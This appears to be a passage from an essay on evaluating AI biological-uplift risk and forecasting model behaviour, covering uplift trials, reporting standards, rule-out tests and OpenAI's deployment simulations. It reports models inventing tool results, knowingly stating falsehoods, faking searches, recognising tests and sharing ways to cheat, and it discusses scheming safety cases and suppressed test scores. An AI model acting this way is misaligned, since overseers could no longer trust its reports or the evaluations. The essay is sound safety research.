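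A ratio has problems besides the ceiling that made Anthropic's fivefold threshold so odd. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. But if ten people each have a 10% chance of success without AI, there is a 35% chance that none of them succeeds. A single success in the group with AI would then trigger the most serious warning, even though people could already succeed without AI.

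The framework's statistical advice is more useful. Because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, it recommends that trials have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, and gives a fivefold increase in the success rate as an example. If 5% of people succeed unaided, detecting a fivefold increase takes about 75 people per group, almost the size of the Active Site trial, and detecting a doubling takes about 700 per group. If only 1% succeed unaided, even a fivefold increase takes about 470 per group to detect. The hardest tasks, which are often the most relevant to serious harm, therefore need the largest trials.

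Researchers who find no significant uplift should also test whether their data exclude an uplift large enough to matter. When the Active Site researchers combined all their tasks, the interval for the uplift ratio on a typical task ran from 0.74 to 2.62. For the novices and models tested, this is good evidence against a fivefold uplift on such a task, but not against a doubling.

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build weapons, so they use harmless *proxy tasks*. Under the framework, researchers would score tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. It is unclear how strong the prediction must be. The threshold in one place is more than 25% of the variation explained (a correlation above 0.5), but in another it is a correlation of 0.25 (about 6% explained). Since nobody can run the dangerous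 task itself, researchers would still have to assume that uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on that task.

### Fuller reports

Better reporting is cheaper than new trials. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist of what developers should publish about chemical and biological benchmarks. The checklist covers the test's relevance to a threat, how graders score it, how testers elicited the model's performance, how well people do on the test, and how the developer interpreted the results.

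Several items on the checklist would make a developer's claims easier to verify. The developer's report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, what evidence would disprove its conclusions, and whether the developer wrote down those conditions beforehand. It should also predict how models will perform in the near future. If Anthropic had followed the checklist in 2025, Ho and Berg might not have had to guess what a threshold of 125% meant.

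McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard measures how well tests are reported, not how good the tests are. A developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test. Still, an outsider who can see how the test works might notice that it is useless.

### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence about AI and biological risk from least to most convincing: theoretical arguments, tests of models, real-world uplift trials, and incidents or near misses. Even an incident might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attacker couldn't have carried it out without AI. SecureBio guesses that the first offenders will be people who were already almost capable of an attack.

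SecureBio estimates that an uplift trial large enough to be convincing costs millions of dollars, while a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands to develop and much less to run again. It therefore suggests looking for *correlates of uplift*, cheap tests whose results track those of trials. Vaccine researchers similarly use easily measured immune responses to estimate how well a vaccine protects people.

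Researchers would record how trial participants used a model and note where its advice helped or misled them. They would then find or write test questions about the same problems. If differences between models on those questions matched differences in uplift, the questions could stand in for a trial when the next model came out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests a formula for this:

expected uplift = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

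Each score comes from a benchmark, and past trials determine the weights. Developers would run a new trial only as an occasional check or when the formula predicted a worrying uplift.

This is probably the most promising way to connect cheap tests to something closer to harm, but there is hardly any data for it. A formula with three weights can usually fit three trials perfectly even if it is meaningless, so researchers would need several more trials to test it. SecureBio considers only the Active Site trial large enough so far, and its participants could switch between models, so it can't show which model gave more uplift. The reanalysis of the trial's cloning task is a small start because it identified particular mistakes that researchers could check for in newer models.

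The formula would also have to work for models stronger than any in the trials. SecureBio notes that benchmark scores tend to rise smoothly, but coding agents became popular suddenly once they were good enough for real work. A formula fitted to earlier models would not have predicted that jump, and could miss a similar one in biology.

### Rule-out evidence

A test can be useful without predicting uplift. If a model with the dangerous ability would almost certainly pass, then failing the test is evidence that a model lacks that ability, even if many harmless models pass too.

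Failing a test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, even when passing is only weak evidence that the model has it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. A model with the ability would fail the test 5% of the time, and a model without it would fail half the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops from 20% to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 32%.

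This depends on good elicitation. If careless testing meant that dangerous models failed 40% of the time, a failure would lower the chance only from 20% to 17%. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one kind of software flaw in a benchmark's original tests. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

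Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. They allow an exception in principle for human misuse, because testers would only have to find more of the model's capabilities than attackers could. A developer has some advantages over attackers, such as access to a version without safety training, but loses most of them if the weights become public.

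Narrow claims that a model lacks a capability also need less evidence than broad ones. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model couldn't secretly work against its developers because it was bad at the necessary skills. The reviewers judged the model's poor test results moderate support for narrow claims about the behaviours tested. They found only weak support for the kind of broader claim developers usually want to make, in this case that the model would lack the stealth of the most capable people when in real use.

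Under one policy that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, a company first runs preliminary tests to try to rule out a hazardous ability, and runs more thorough ones if it can't. This is sensible, but SecureBio warns that wrongly ruling out a danger does far more harm than a false alarm. And once a model does well on the preliminary tests, as leading models now do on many biology tests, those tests provide no further information.

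### Forecasting how a model will behave

OpenAI has shown how well narrow forecasts can work under good conditions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply.

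An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour, and an AI grader counted 20 known kinds. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crimes. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. The forecast for each kind was the share of simulated replies that contained it. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

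The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misstating or inventing tool results** | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| **Helping with violent wrongdoing** | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| **Hateful content** | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| **Knowingly presenting false information** | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
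| **Using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search** | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the first two almost exactly. Its worst forecast was 21 times too low, while a forecast of no change would have been about 3 times too low. Most of the large errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product, and these differences may be fixable. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

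The simulation was best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of harmful content changed by at least half in 13 comparisons. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7.

Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change. Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast overall, but found no support for this. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed substantially, but on only 3 of the 9 that didn't.

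They registered their forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts six weeks later, before looking at the results. The original forecasts didn't clearly beat either alternative. After seeing the results, they also corrected two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. To their credit, they published all of this, which makes the method much easier to judge.

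The simulation largely avoided the problem of models recognising tests. Another copy of a model, shown complete records, labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. OpenAI simulated about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, using a second model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original session, the code and past responses, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

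Outsiders can also use the method, though less accurately. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.4 using an old public collection of ChatGPT conversations, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Why the same method can't forecast a catastrophe

OpenAI could check these forecasts because the behaviours were common and visible in its own records. Even extremist content, at 4.6 cases per 100,000 replies, would appear about 32 times in a sample of 700,000. The conversations used for the forecast were also very similar to the later ones. The test therefore matched the outcome in both breadth and content, which probably mattered more than how narrow the categories were.

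Catastrophic misuse has none of these advantages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of including even one case. Researchers could oversample risky conversations and correct for this, but that works only if the old conversations include the kind of request that triggers the failure. A model with new abilities may attract users who make requests its predecessor never received.

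A determined attacker also reacts to what the model does. The simulation generates only one reply, so it doesn't show whether they would rephrase a refused request or switch to another company's model. OpenAI's records wouldn't show what happened next in a laboratory, either. A reply is labelled "helping with violent wrongdoing" when the grader objects to it, whether or not any violence follows.

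The grading method also limits what the results show, even for common behaviours. The same AI judge graded both the simulated and the real replies, so strictly speaking, the researchers predicted how often that judge would flag a reply.

### Training to the test, secrecy and new threats

A precise target gives developers something specific to train for. They usually want high benchmark scores, but they may want a low score on a dangerous-capability test. SecureBio worries that a company could suppress a model's performance on the test while its underlying ability kept growing. Testers can respond by keeping some questions private and using several different tests. Companies have the same incentive when a target is loose, and they can interpret it in their own favour without training anything.

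Publishing a precise test can also be dangerous. The closer a biology test is to a real threat, the more it may reveal about which problems an attacker needs to solve. Keeping the test private protects that information but prevents most scientists from finding mistakes in it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. Forecasters could still predict the score, but they would have to trust the body about what the score means.

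Trials also go out of date, sometimes within months, but a positive result should last longer than a negative one. One reader of SecureBio's essay pointed out that if a model gives people uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too. A finding of no uplift applies only to the models tested and perhaps to weaker ones, so developers who want reassurance have to repeat their trials much more often than those who have already found a danger.

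The hardest objection to answer is that a threat may come by a route nobody listed. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, and that warning signs may not appear before the dangerous ability does. For example, testing agents one at a time would not have shown that they would use OpenAI's message board to share ways to cheat. RepliBench's list of tasks could also miss a route that nobody thought to include.

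Open-ended searches can help find behaviours that nobody listed beforehand. OpenAI's audit of simulated conversations would have found one such behaviour, the calculator trick, before the release of GPT-5.1, which introduced it. But the trick was fairly common, and researchers ran that check after they already knew about it.

### Broad categories as reasons for caution

Some people would object that this argument treats a threshold as a forecast, when its real purpose is to make a company careful. A broad category such as "biological uplift" can cover routes that no test includes. It also gives companies and governments a shared subject to argue about before the science is settled. Barnett and Thiergart are otherwise pessimistic about evaluations, but they think evaluations are useful as coordination points for this kind of decision.

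When a mistake could be catastrophic, caution may not require a precise forecast. Suppose stricter safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a disaster that costs $10 billion. They are worth buying if the chance of that disaster is above 0.5%. A developer who thinks the chance is between 1% and 20% doesn't need a narrower estimate to decide. Anthropic reasoned roughly this way when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model had reached the threshold. SecureBio argues that biosecurity has to accept more uncertainty than drug approval does, because an attack could happen before the evidence is certain.

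This is a good reason to act on a broad category, but it doesn't justify leaving the category undefined forever. If the trigger applies to every leading model, it can't help a developer decide which one needs the most protection. Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate users, such as biologists whose ordinary questions the filters block. At some point, someone will want to know whether a particular safeguard is still necessary, and they can't work that out from "we can't rule out uplift". They might be able to with a narrower claim that testers have tried hard to disprove, such as that people using the model still fail at a step they can't avoid.
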